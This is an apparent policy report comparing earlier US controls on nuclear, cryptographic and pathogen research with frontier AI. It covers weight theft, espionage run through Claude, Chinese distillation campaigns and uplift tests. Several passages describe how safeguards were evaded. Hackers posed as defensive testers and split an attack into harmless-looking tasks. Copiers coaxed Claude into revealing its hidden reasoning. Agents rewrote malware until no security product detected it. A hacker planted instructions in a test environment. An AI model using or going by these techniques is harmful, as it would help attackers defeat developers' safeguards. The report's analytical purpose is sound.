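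The NSA also influenced cryptography without silencing anyone, through standards and grants. It helped to set the Data Encryption Standard, which banks and federal agencies later used, and pressed the standard's designer, IBM, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56. A shorter key gives an attacker fewer possibilities to try, so a rich intelligence agency might break the code while a thief could not. Corrigan-Gibbs thinks influence over standards and grants served the NSA better than its attempts at suppression.

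### Encryption as a munition

Publication inside the United States was now free in practice, but the arms export rules still classed encryption products as munitions, so a company needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad. This requirement mattered little while the buyers were mostly governments, but it became very important once ordinary software and internet commerce needed strong encryption.

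The Clinton administration first tried a technical compromise. On 16 April 1993 it announced "a voluntary program" based on the Clipper chip, according to ACM (1994), the computer scientists' professional society. The chip would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but the government would keep copies of the keys so that police and intelligence agencies with legal authority could listen. Customers had little reason to buy encryption that the government could unlock, and the program failed within a few years.

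Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, attacked the export rules in court. He had written an encryption program, and the rules required him to register it as if it were a weapon before he could publish it. He sued in February 1995. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* gives the sequence:

- In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel held that source code, the text in which programmers write software, is speech that the First Amendment protects.
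- In December 1996 she held that the arms rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before anyone has spoken. Just before her ruling, the government moved nonmilitary encryption from the arms rules to the Commerce Department's export controls.
- In August 1997 she found the new rules unconstitutional too.
- In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed with her. Judge Fletcher wrote that the rules "operate as a prepublication licensing scheme". In September the court withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case.
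- In 2000, before the rehearing, the government loosened the rules again, and the court sent the case back. In 2003 Patel dismissed it because Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

Bernstein won every ruling on the merits, but the appeals court's opinion never became binding, so the case was not the final victory for code as free speech that people often remember. How much protection the opinion offers AI developers today is a separate legal question. Twice the government changed its rules shortly before a court could rule on them, giving up part of a control to avoid a precedent against all of it.

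Besides the lawsuit, the government faced pressure from software companies, which were losing foreign sales to competitors who faced no such rules. By 2000, roughly 23 years after Meyer's letter, it let them export most commercial encryption after a technical review. Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that the damage had been smaller than he had feared, because the new systems spread slowly and there was little demand for them outside governments. He also said that, given the choice again, he would have asked how quickly the researchers could protect American companies' information. This is one retired official's recollection, but he had led the effort at control. Defenders needed the dangerous knowledge as much as attackers did, and the same is true of AI models that find software flaws.

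### Pathogen research

In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. A US federal advisory board asked the teams and their journals to leave out the methods, but changed its mind a few months later, and both papers appeared in 2012. The board could only advise, but the Dutch government required Ron Fouchier, of the Dutch team, to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised paper to the journal *Science*.

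The US government had a stronger tool in its research grants. In October 2014, after a series of accidents in federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Such experiments give a germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services replaced it with case-by-case review.

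The Covid pandemic revived the issue because some people believed that the virus had come from a laboratory. A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. One day earlier, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the National Institutes of Health, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The new policy came out on 28 July 2026, almost 15 months after the order, even though the administration wanted strict rules and needed no vote in Congress to write them.

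The US government's policy on high-risk life science research restricts dangerous gain-of-function research and certain research abroad (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). It replaces a list of named germs with a judgement about what an experiment could lead to. It ends federal funding for seven types of experiment, including reviving extinct germs such as the 1918 flu virus. An independent board takes over risk reviews from the agencies that fund the work, and violators can lose federal life-science grants for five years. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) gives the fullest account of the dispute over the policy in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

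Scientists mostly objected that the policy was vague. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, thought it could prove either too lax or too strict. Of 40 projects the government had suspended in 2025, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy could weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. A rule based on possible consequences is hard to evade, but researchers struggle to follow it because they can't tell in advance what it forbids. An AI rule written around "dangerous capabilities" would have the same problem.

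The government enforces the policy by withholding grants, and it would need an act of Congress to impose binding rules on privately funded research. The policy has the White House science office convene a group to monitor dangers where AI and biology overlap, but it does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

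### The cases compared

| | Nuclear technology | Cryptography | Pathogen research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | War, then Hiroshima and Soviet spying | Academic papers of 1976 and 1977 | H5N1 papers, laboratory accidents, Covid |
| Instrument | Wartime secrecy, then a statute | Secrecy orders, export rules, voluntary review | Conditions on federal grants |
| Time to become law | Under a year after Hiroshima | Never; the draft bill failed | No general statute after 15 years |
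| Who resisted | Scientists, later industry | Academics, software companies | Researchers and their societies |
| Rolled back? | Partly, in 1954 | Mostly, 1996 to 2000 | Pause lifted in 2017; stricter since 2026 |

With earlier dangerous technologies, officials used powers they already had, and new law came quickly only after an indisputable event. Frontier AI fits this pattern so far, with an export order in June 2026 and no statute. On this evidence, a law imposing a standing approval requirement would probably pass quickly only after a visible disaster or a spy scandal. Without one, it could take decades or never pass.

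The government's two strongest means of control, ownership and grants, are mostly missing for AI. It owned the bomb project and funds most of the pathogen research it restricts, but private investors fund frontier models. That pushes officials towards export rules, which they also used for encryption until commercial demand led them to relax the rules. But encryption mainly protected its users, and a model that can break into a power grid is harder to defend in public. Commercial pressure against control may therefore be weaker this time, or may lead to something like the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies own nuclear reactors under federal licence.

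How long a control lasts seems to depend on who notices it. Secrecy orders on obscure inventors lasted 27 years, while the orders against Davida and the Seattle engineers ended within months of newspapers learning about them. The order against Anthropic, which cut off customers worldwide, lasted 18 days. If this pattern holds, a secret testing framework could last much longer, because it burdens a few companies that have reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

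### What the comparison leaves out

These three cases don't show how likely federal control is. All three technologies are famous because the government acted on them, so counting them would give a meaningless rate of three out of three. A real base rate would also have to include technologies that officials found alarming but mostly left alone.

Around 2000, prominent technologists warned that nanotechnology could produce tiny self-copying machines that might run out of control. Congress ordered a study of such machines in a 2003 law, but the law's main purpose was to fund more work on nanotechnology. Made-to-order DNA is a less clear-cut example of alarm without intervention. Officials have worried for two decades that a customer could, in principle, order the genes of a dangerous virus by mail. Yet federal guidance issued in 2010 only asked sellers to screen their orders, and they were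 free to ignore it for more than ten years. Nobody seems to have compiled a full list of such cases, so we can't yet tell whether the government usually intervenes when a technology causes alarm.

The choice of comparison can also decide the answer in advance. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for RAND, Vermeer (2024) matches each precedent to a different kind of AI. He considers nuclear controls a reasonable model if AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. If AI poses little risk, the light rules of the early internet are enough. If it is dangerous but easy to get, he suggests genetic engineering as the model and advises caution about copying the approach to encryption. Frontier AI in 2026 fits two of these descriptions, because training the best model takes an enormous data centre, but a somewhat weaker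 model is free to download a few months later. Someone who calls AI "the new atomic bomb" is therefore assuming that the data centres matter more than the models anyone can download.

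## Reported cases of hostile states obtaining US AI capabilities

Since 2025, the reported cases of hostile states obtaining American AI capabilities have mostly involved accounts on hosted models, many of them under false names, and rarely a break-in. This may partly reflect who reports the cases. Anthropic has published most of the evidence, chiefly about its own models, and a state that had stolen a model's weights would try to hide the theft. Many of the cases also concern Chinese companies rather than the Chinese government. If Alibaba copies an American model, China's army doesn't necessarily have it, although TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* relayed claims in August 2026 that the army was benefiting too.

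### Theft

The usual framework for judging theft comes from RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They sorted attackers into five classes and gave each a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A laboratory at a given level can probably keep out attackers of that class:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- SL3: crime syndicates and insiders.
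- SL4: the standard operations of leading state agencies.
- SL5: an operation to which one of the best of those agencies gives top priority.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the full report, counts 38 distinct kinds of attack. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the most capable attackers are institutions whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

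There appears to be no public confirmation that a state has stolen the weights of an American frontier model. This is only weak evidence that the weights are safe. If most frontier laboratories are at about SL2 or SL3, as the speaker in *Security* estimated, a state that made theft a priority could probably succeed. Perhaps no state has tried hard enough, or a skilled thief has gone unnoticed. A company that discovered a theft would also have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and an intelligence agency might keep quiet to watch what the thief did next.

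The clearest proven theft involved information about hardware and software rather than a model. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023 he had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software that run Google's AI data centres while pursuing ventures with technology companies in China. Because of those dates, the case reveals little about security today, but a court has tested the evidence, unlike the evidence behind the companies' own reports of misuse.

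Methods are also harder to guard than weights. A set of weights is one enormous file, so a laboratory can at least monitor attempts to copy it out. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that a technical insight is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal it. Even if every laboratory kept its weights in an SL5 data centre, an employee who changed jobs could still take the "algorithmic secrets" that worried Aschenbrenner.

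One attempt to access an unreleased model is on record, and it came from a criminal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking hacker who had previously extorted hotel-booking companies. He planted malicious instructions in the automated test environment of a company that works with AI models and obtained its keys to several developers' systems. He then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Anthropic reported that he wanted access to a pre-release version of its Claude model and that he tried more than a dozen methods, all of which failed. Using the model would have been less serious than stealing it, but his choice of target matters for policy because outside testers have access to models that the public can't reach, and a government review would add more testers.

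### Spying through hosted models

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers using Claude to spy. It published the case that November as *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security company, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, with people making a few decisions, such as whether to move from scanning a network to breaking into it. Claude sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

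The November report gave outsiders little to check, because it listed none of the addresses or file signatures that security teams normally publish after an attack. The September 2026 report lists these details for several cases. Its most serious state case involves a group whose work, Anthropic says, matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the full development kit for a drone's vision system. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, to infect the phones and laptops of particular guests. Microsoft described the same Wi-Fi method in July 2026, which gives the account some independent support.

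Claude reduced the work this operation required more than it changed the methods. Security products work partly by recognising known malware, so attackers used to spend days rebuilding theirs after each detection. The Russian group had AI agents watch for detections, rewrite whatever had been caught and test it until no product recognised it. Anthropic says attackers can outrun defenders this way "at least in theory".

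The reported Chinese operation of 2026 is harder to attribute to a state. Chinese-speaking operators, probably in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations and had Claude search security products around the clock for unknown flaws. One automated search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Thirteen agents collected public material from American military and government sites. But two of the operators were undergraduates, one of them applying for a job at a Chinese security company, and they kept their hands-on break-ins to victims inside China. They might have been contractors, or students building a portfolio. The report also covers an Iran-linked operation, singled out by Basu (2026) in *Anthropic report*, that used Claude to help target US naval forces.

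Publishing such cases advertises Anthropic's vigilance and Claude's power, but it also means admitting that Russian spies used Claude to steal from Ukrainian drone makers, so the company is unlikely to have invented them. It is more plausible that Anthropic exaggerated how much of the work Claude did, since nobody outside the company can see the logs.

The attackers in these operations used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, Anthropic's cheaper, generally available models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Either the stronger safeguards on those two worked, or the attackers didn't need models that capable.

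Some users in hostile states reached Claude without knowing it. Anthropic found that two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, were secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi when he loaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether a person under surveillance was behaving abnormally. Another, who used DeepSeek, was handling data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry, and his requests revealed working passwords for a government database to Anthropic. In its June letter, the Commerce Department had warned of diversion to military-intelligence users, and the relays gave people of roughly that kind access to Claude.

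### Distillation

Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed those requests partly to collect Claude's answers as training data. In February, Anthropic accused them and a third developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and its answer (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June.

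The September report gave much larger numbers. It attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and counted exchanges for five of them, over periods of very different length:

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
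| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

DeepSeek had the second-highest daily rate, behind Alibaba and well ahead of Moonshot. The Alibaba figure is five times the one in the June letter, which covered an overlapping period. Either the traffic surged over the summer or Anthropic at first missed most of it. If Anthropic missed it, the other figures may also be too low.

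Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers bought access from resellers, known in the trade as transfer stations. These resellers open accounts in bulk with stolen cards, false identities and stolen keys. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic moved to another pool. Some developers didn't use accounts at all. SenseTime, for example, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, judged direct attacks simple enough to stop but called buying transcripts an elusive route.

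#### What a copy contains

A modern model works through a problem in writing before it answers. This reasoning is the most valuable thing to copy, because a weaker model trained on it learns how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is. Anthropic therefore hides the raw reasoning and returns only a coded reference to it. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. Alibaba told Claude, in a fixed instruction attached to every request, to write out its reasoning before the answer. Another laboratory tested different tricks in over 12,000 requests and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

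The copier still needs a capable model of its own to start from and many chips to train it on. The original model's safeguards do not carry over, and it is disputed how far its dangerous skills do. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distilled models got better at biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either, because general reasoning helps with both. If so, filtering out hacking questions won't prevent hacking ability from being copied. But Anthropic has not shown how large the effect is in the Chinese models.

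The American agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Fable 5, but tests in July suggest that any copying by then had not brought the model level with the top American ones in cyberattack ability. The British and American government testing centres reported the tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test asks a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

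Zhipu's behaviour shows that developers want American models' hacking skills specifically. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu wrote hacking puzzles based on published security flaws and tried to collect Fable's solutions. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu's staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

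#### The official response and the dispute

The federal government took up the accusation on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They advised American companies to look for suspicious accounts, slightly degrade their answers to suspected copiers and share intelligence with one another. The advisory did not restrict any company's releases.

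The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI development. It may be true, but the advisory is careless on important points. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those two models came out in August and September 2025, after that period had ended and long after DeepSeek released R1 in January. Later versions of R1 and V3 might explain some of the list, but not the dates. The advisory also says that Moonshot extracted significant data from Fable 5, while Anthropic's report, published two days later, says Moonshot's relayed requests went overwhelmingly to Opus. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out that the disclosures don't measure how much of China's progress came from distillation. They count exchanges,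 which shows how hard the companies tried, but measuring the effect would require an estimate of how good Qwen or Kimi would have been without those exchanges.

China's commerce ministry said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, who called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the whole industry uses distillation. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, a company Anthropic named three months later. He is right that the technique is ordinary, and Anthropic agrees, but its complaint is about fake accounts, concealment and scale. Fortune (2026) also raised the question of where standard industry practice begins.

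Anthropic has a stake in the argument because it competes with these companies and has long supported export controls on chips. In February it argued that fast Chinese progress does not prove that the controls fail, because much of the progress is copied and copying at scale takes advanced chips. The argument is coherent, but it lets Anthropic treat Chinese success as a reason for controls, when others would treat it as evidence against them.

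It is uncertain whether anyone can stop distillation. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) concluded that no one can, while *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) argued that Washington already has the tools to go after the resellers. Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards had cut the data available to copiers by 90 to 99% while blocking fewer than 0.1% of innocent requests. These are early figures from the company that built the safeguards, and they don't account for transcripts that a reseller sold last spring. If the figures hold up, a developer can do much to stop copying without withdrawing its model from sale.

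### Open release and the gap in months

An adversary that can download a good enough open model doesn't need fake accounts to use American ones. How much capability it gives up depends on how far the best open models, which are Chinese, lag behind the best American models.

CAISI published the most fully explained measurement in May 2026, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used a method from school examinations that gives each model a number for ability, θ, and each task a number for difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and approaches 1 as ability increases. CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then rescaled the abilities so that each additional 200 points triples the odds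 of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a typical task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4's lag in months by finding the American model V4 had caught up with, which was GPT-5, then about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with models only two months old. The estimates differ mainly because DeepSeek picked the benchmarks it reported, while CAISI committed to its list in advance and included tests that outsiders could not have trained on. CAISI is not neutral either, since its mandate includes assessing adversaries' AI and the White House wants American leadership, but its procedure was more demanding.

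A single overall score also obscures the differences in ability that matter most for security. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, where both scored 96% on one contest, but it solved an estimated 32% of CAISI's hard hacking puzzles, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. The comparison covers only released models, so the gap between Chinese models and whatever American laboratories had not released must have been wider.

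Since then the estimates have mostly fallen. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap between open and closed models in hacking alone at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

In December, AISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three cyber ranges, which are simulated corporate networks that a model has to break into step by step (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Neither model finished AISI's hardest range. Mythos 5 was one of two models that the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic in June to keep from foreigners. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. Kimi refused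 none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

| Estimate | Model | Area tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five areas | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks it chose | About 2 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Best open models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
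| Tom's Hardware on Mozilla, September 2026 | Chinese open models | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three cyber ranges | 4 months to release, 5 to open weights |

Kimi K3 was far behind in July, yet its successor was level with Mythos 5 by autumn. Moonshot may have improved very quickly, but the tests also differ, because writing one difficult exploit takes different skills from working through a whole network. Mythos 5 was also no longer the frontier by then. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on a general index, even though it had reached an earlier American model's level within 93 days. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. However, a model a few months behind the frontier could now do more damage than before.

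### What a limit on American releases would close

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to only a few organisations and saw no attempt to distil it, so the model offers a rough test of whether restricting a release slows China down. If Chinese progress depended on copying the models American companies sell, Mythos 5 should have taken longer to match than the others. It took four months, at the short end of AISI's usual range. This is only weak evidence that restriction doesn't slow China down, because Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, was available for most of the summer. If general reasoning carries over, as Anthropic believes, Moonshot could have learned from Fable or Opus what it couldn't learn from Mythos. A clean test would need a model with no related public models, which companies rarely build.

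Limiting access would reduce hosted misuse more directly, because nobody can run an espionage campaign on a model they can't reach. But the Russian and Chinese operators used ordinary commercial models, so a rule covering only frontier models would not have stopped them, and one broad enough to include Opus would take away tools that most American programmers use. Distillation presents the same problem, since Zhipu moved to an older model and another company. A limit would have to cover every American developer with similarly capable models, or the copiers would switch to one it missed.

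Limiting model releases does very little to prevent theft and may even make it more likely, because a state that cannot rent a model under a false name has more reason to steal it. The US also cannot recall Kimi K3.1 Pro through regulation.

The main remaining benefit of holding a model back is therefore the time it gives defenders. Judging by Mythos 5, they have four or five months before adversaries can download an equivalent. If the US government holds a model back for longer than that, adversaries can get an equivalent while American companies outside the approved group are still waiting for access.

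## Tests of what frontier models add for criminals and terrorists

Most criminals and terrorists have no skilled hackers or biologists on staff, and officials fear that a model could do those experts' work for them. Foreign intelligence services already employ such experts, so a model mostly saves them time. By spring 2026, tests had found that the best model could do hacking work that used to require rare specialists. In biology, models answer written questions better than most experts, but the largest laboratory trial found no clear sign that they help beginners complete the lab work.

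### Uplift

The usual measure is uplift, meaning what a person achieves with a model minus what the same person achieves with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Nobody can attempt a task for the first time twice, so a controlled trial assigns people at random to two groups and compares them:

uplift = share who succeed with a model and the internet − share who succeed with the internet alone

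Because access to the model is assigned at random, the groups are alike on average, and a large difference in their results probably comes from the model. Some studies report the ratio of success rates instead of the difference, which can leave a very different impression when success is rare. A rise from 1% to 3%, for example, triples the success rate but adds only two percentage points. The ratio matters more to a government worried about thousands of potential attackers, while the difference matters more to someone asking whether a particular attacker will succeed.

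Testing a model on exam questions is quicker, but it doesn't show whether a beginner could use the answers. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to the testing organisation METR (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that experts write such questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. A written exam also doesn't test whether anyone can do the physical work.

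Hacking is different because the model can carry out the attack itself. The user's skill therefore matters less, and a test of the model alone is fairly close to a real attack.

### Hacking

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to about 50 organisations, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's own tests. Anthropic put a program and its source code on an isolated system, gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw, and left it to work. The model found thousands of flaws that it rated as serious, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Professional reviewers checked 198 of its reports and gave 89% of them exactly the same severity rating as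 the model had.

The searches were cheap by the standards of professional security research. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen flaws. One was 27 years old and would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the cost of all thousand runs is the fairer measure. Carlini and colleagues thought that another discovery, a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, would be hard to turn into a working attack.

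Outsiders could not check most of this in April, because over 99% of the flaws still had no fix and Anthropic withheld the details. It published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that it could later prove it had them. Tests that use known flaws that have already been fixed are easier to verify. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two such tests, both led by university researchers. An exploit is code that turns a flaw into an attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the British government's own results.

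| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, by Anthropic | Write exploits for flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine | 181 working exploits | Claude Opus 4.6: 2 in several hundred attempts |
| ExploitBench | Take control of the engine inside Chrome | 21 of 41 flaws | Other models in the same set-up: none |
| ExploitGym | Exploit a given flaw within two hours | 157 of 898 flaws | Claude Opus 4.6: 15 |
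| AISI's expert puzzles | Break into a system to retrieve hidden text | 73% | Before April 2025, no model could complete one |
| AISI's "The Last Ones" | Take over a simulated company network in 32 steps | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Claude Opus 4.6: 16 steps on average |

AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack. This test's result is the most useful for judging criminal use, because a real intrusion requires many linked steps. But no one was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access. That limitation matters little to ransomware gangs, because many of their victims are small and weakly defended.

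The evidence on unskilled users is thinner. Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a complete one the next morning. This is an anecdote, and the engineers know far more about computers than most people do. A trial that gave ordinary people the same model would be better evidence, though they would probably succeed too if the model really needs only a paragraph of instructions.

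Later tests suggest that Mythos Preview's results were not a fluke. In May, a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both exceeded even the faster trend. Anthropic and OpenAI reached roughly this level within weeks of each other.

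On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro came out at the start of that period and matched the later Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. At least for network attacks, criminals can now download a model roughly as capable as the one Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell in April.

### Biology

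The best evidence on biology comes from a trial that Hong and colleagues ran for the non-profit Active Site between June and August 2025. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. The participants worked alone on basic tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. All of them had the internet, and half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters against dangerous biology switched off.

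Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have slightly lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it, but a tenfold increase is very unlikely.

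Too few people in either group succeeded for the main result to show that models had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). They had also expected more people to succeed, with forecasts averaging 12% without models and 27% with them. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the results.

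Results on written tasks were very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave beginners up to 13 hours on difficult problems and found that those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The study was small. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did most of the written work, and 47 others typically did one programming task each. The models alone often did better than the people using them, so more skilled users could presumably have got more out of them.

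The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) interprets these two studies as showing that models help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. Participants' ratings in the laboratory trial support this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of it.

But the difficulty of laboratory work can't be the whole explanation, because a large study that involved no lab work also found little uplift in biology. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Some used an unreleased model and others had only a search engine. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which had been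 written with the model. To count as uplift, an improvement had to be statistically significant, amount to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. Only the radiological plans met that standard, and the biological plans improved the least. Amazon, which owned the model, added safeguards and retested it before wider release.

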